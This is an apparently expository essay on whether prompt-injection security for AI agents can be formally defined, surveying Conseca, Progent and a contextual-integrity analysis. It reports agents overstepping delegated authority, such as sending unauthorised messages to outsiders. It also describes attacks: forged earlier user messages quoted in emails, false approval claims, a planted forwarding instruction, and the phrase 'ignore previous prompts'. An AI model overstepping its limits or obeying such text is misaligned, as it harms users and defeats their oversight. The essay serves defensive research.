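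EurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security* (2025) announced a one-day workshop in Copenhagen on why language models have security vulnerabilities and how to design secure systems from first principles. Four of its five organisers had co-written the paper that introduced the separation score for instructions and data. The programme lists talks on provable safety and the trade-offs of system-level defences, but no conclusions.

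### Who writes the policy

Differential privacy is so general partly because its policy hardly changes from one use to the next. No single record may affect the answer much, whatever the database and the question. Someone still has to choose ε and decide what counts as a record. According to Günnemann and colleagues, defining a record is harder for language models, because what needs protecting might be one document, all of a user's data, or a secret that several users share. But these decisions are small compared with writing a policy for an agent, because that policy has to specify the permitted actions, which depend on what the user has just asked for.

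In the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, the agent needs permission to comment on issue 745. Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs permission to write. But the agent has already read the issue page, where a stranger may have left an instruction. A model that works out the new permissions from everything the agent has read could obey that instruction. Clearing the agent's memory first is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues leave the problem open but suggest policy languages that let a program work out how each new policy changes the agent's privileges, and assistants that ask the user to clarify a vague request.

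Text that an agent reads can also change its task legitimately. If the page says that issue 745 depends on another issue, a good assistant might summarise both, even though the user never mentioned the second. An injected instruction to go to some other page reaches the agent in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

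Neither is easy to determine. Web browsers face a similar problem because they run code from many sites, but a browser usually knows which address a script came from, and the site's owner can list the permitted sources. An agent has no comparable record of where its instructions came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that defences that label data by source depend on correct labels for their security, but none of the systems it surveys fully specifies how to assign them.

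### Proofs that rest on a probabilistic component

A language model could write the policy or judge whether a new instruction is legitimate. Either job would make the model part of the trusted computing base, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it "perhaps impossible" to build provable defences on such a component. They compare the model with a processor's no-execute bit, which marks regions of memory that the processor must never run as code. Defences against memory attacks need this bit to work every time. A model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time fails in the other 1% of cases, and attackers can search for those cases and exploit them.

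Randomness alone does not rule out a general definition, since Goldwasser and Micali's encryption and differential privacy both use it. Their proofs limit what an attacker can gain whatever the attacker sends, whereas a model's 99% success rate at blocking attacks is an average over a set of tests. Requiring ten separate approvals would reduce an attacker's chance of success to 10⁻²⁰ if every hostile text had an independent 1% chance of passing each time, but a text that fools the model every time would get all ten approvals.

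Provable defences also need an assumption. Cryptographers assume that problems such as factoring are hard, and system designers assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues say it is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI agents. "Perhaps impossible" is therefore a judgement about current knowledge, and they offer no proof of it. This judgement also does not apply to a monitor that works without trusting the model, although someone still has to give that monitor a policy.

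### Prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data misses the main problem. Suppose an email asks an assistant to process a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is not an instruction, and what matters is whether it is true. A defence that lets nothing in the email influence the assistant will also ignore genuine approvals.

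They define prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. According to this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its setting. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from information to actions:

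| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee, or someone posing as the employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The department head's approval |

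An attacker supplies a false value for one of these parameters, such as an approval that nobody gave. Familiar attacks fit this description too. An attacker who imitates a system message gives a false sender, and one who writes "ignore previous prompts" claims authority they don't have.

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said something neutral, for example that an automated reply would be fine. Two filters given only the emails scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5.

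The emails then went to an assistant whose user had asked only for something like a summary. An ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. A version trained with Meta-SecAlign to resist injections did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim raised the rate by only three or four percentage points, so these models mostly ignored the limits of the user's request with or without it. They may have done so partly because they had standing instructions to send replies without asking whenever they judged this appropriate.

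False claims mattered much more when an attacking model could revise its emails after each failure. The attacking model got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email, so the agent took the forgery for the user's own words. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

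A system such as CaMeL should stop these attacks. The user had asked for a summary, so a plan written in advance would contain no step that sends mail, however convincing the forgery. Such systems have more trouble when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads.

Agents also overstepped their authority without being attacked. In one experiment, a colleague's email thread combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% and zero. In another experiment, the agents received a request beyond what the user had delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out 29.9% of the time with no history, but only 7.0% of the time after seeing some legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro improved much less, from 32.2% to 24.2%. Vague delegation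 therefore accounts for part of the problem, and users can reduce it by stating limits.

### Two situations that look the same

The claim that agents may always be vulnerable rests on missing information, whereas Vassilev's theorems concern what a checker can prove. Consider two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same things. In one, the department head approved the refund. In the other, a thief made up the approval. Let p be the probability that the agent pays. It has to be the same in both situations, so

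Pr[agent pays the thief] + Pr[agent refuses the genuine refund] = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that pays 20% of the time refuses 80% of the genuine requests. One of the two error rates must be at least 1/2, however intelligent the agent is.

A human clerk who received the same email and had no way to check it would face the same trade-off, so a careful company has the clerk call the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a reliable check lets the agent tell the two situations apart, in which case the theorem no longer applies. They do not prove that every deployment contains a pair of situations the agent cannot tell apart. They argue informally that attackers can invent endless contexts while each verification method covers only some of them, so fully autonomous agents will keep meeting claims they cannot check.

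This seems right for an assistant with open-ended duties, but less convincing for a single type of action, such as paying refunds. A rule that every refund needs an approval recorded in the accounts system works against any story an attacker invents, because it restricts the action whatever the story. However, the agent will also refuse or delay genuine refunds if nobody has recorded their approval. This partly answers the NeurIPS organisers' third question. Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable when an agent cannot check a claim, but better checks can reduce it.

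A later paper, *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), restates the argument and studies web pages whose text gets a browser agent to approve access that the user's task never mentioned. It evaluates a check at the endpoint that receives the approval, which is the kind of extra verification the theorem allows for. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) also argues against judging actions by their content alone. It proposes four properties that actions should preserve, including that instructions come from an authorised source, and notes that some attacks are visible only across a sequence of actions.

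### Policies written for each task

If a policy has to fit each task, a language model could write it and ordinary code could enforce it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that works this way. Its policy model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and information the developer trusts, such as a list of email addresses, but not the contents of any messages. In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. Each rule comes with a reason that a person can read.

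In a small test with 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 without a policy. With a fixed policy that forbade all changes, it completed none. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. This illustrates the idea, but a test with a single planted email cannot show how well Conseca would resist a determined attacker.

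Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two limitations as fundamental. A policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that cannot read untrusted messages cannot predict what they will require. For example, a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email contains almost no information the model can use. Villa and colleagues add that an agent under an attacker's control could divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless and satisfy the policy. They also object that Conseca assumes its policy model is secure.

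Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. Suppose a user tells the agent to do whatever a certain email asks. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to contain a to-do list, which says to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the policy model proposes adding the tools for this. Before the new policy takes effect, Progent compares it with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If

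A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then the new policy P′ adds no permissions, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can be true together, makes the comparison. Now suppose one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy model may be fooled into proposing permission to send email, but the solver will detect the expansion.

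Permissions therefore never grow without approval, but the approver has to judge which expansions are legitimate without help from the solver. The to-do list and the injected instruction both arrive as text in an email. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person would face few requests. Human approval may still not be a sufficient safeguard, since few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command.

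On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The guarantee about expansions therefore contributed nothing to the results, which mainly show how well GPT-4o wrote policies against the benchmarks' attacks. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as tricking the agent into preferring the attacker's product, or attacks that change only what the agent writes.

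Conseca keeps hostile text away from the policy but cannot handle tasks that depend on such text. Progent can, but it leaves the hardest decision to whoever approves the expansion. An approver who cannot verify the email faces the same trade-off as the agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem.

### Three positions

Few researchers say outright whether a general definition is possible, but their proposals suggest three positions:

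| Position | Researchers closest to it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A general theory is attainable | Villa and colleagues, Dongol | Every candidate accepts clearly insecure agents or leaves the main question to a separate judgement for each task |
| Only narrow guarantees are attainable | Rando and colleagues, Christodorescu and colleagues | One checkable definition covers many kinds of agent and harm, and useful agents satisfy it |
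| Security must remain an empirical contest | Vassilev, and in part Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | A useful agent with a proven guarantee withstands years of adaptive attacks without needing updates |

The candidates for a general theory have some of the weaknesses in the last column. Villa and colleagues' predicate φ can cover any harm, but someone has to define it for each application. Dongol wants a single criterion for every defence that a formal model of agents can express, but relative security covers only confidentiality and depends on the planner.

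A general definition that takes the policy as an input is much easier to defend than one that also has to supply the policy. Noninterference is of the first kind, since someone first decides which inputs are secret. Some of the disagreement would disappear if researchers specified which kind they meant.

The idea that only narrow guarantees are possible fits the current evidence best, because the existing proofs cover particular properties of particular designs. But this limit may not be permanent. In the 1980s, cryptographers had definitions for single tasks such as encryption, and Canetti's general framework for combining protocols came only in 2001. Narrow guarantees could also be true but not very useful if attackers can do serious harm without violating any of them, for example with a forged invoice that contains no instruction.

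The case for a permanent contest between attackers and defenders is strongest for the model itself. In a talk at Dagstuhl, Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research said that a theory of language models as rich as the one for older machine learning "seems out of reach for the foreseeable future". Without such a theory, proofs about how a model responds to hostile text are unlikely, but proofs about the software around it are still possible. For example, a monitor that withdraws web access before the agent reads any mail doesn't need an update when attackers find new wording. Nobody yet knows how well such monitors would withstand determined attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that there is no standard, independent test in which attackers know how the monitors work, and that researchers have not agreed on what such attackers should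 be able to do.

An empirical contest also produces less lasting knowledge than one might expect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds that studies use different agents, attacks and criteria for success, and concludes that the studies show partial reductions in risk but no general solution. The Dagstuhl working group on benchmarks adds that developers can easily replace one model with the next, and that test data ends up in the training data of later models, so a good score may show only that the model was trained on the test data. The group recommends test environments with changing contents, attacks that work against defences in general, and secure-by-design defences.
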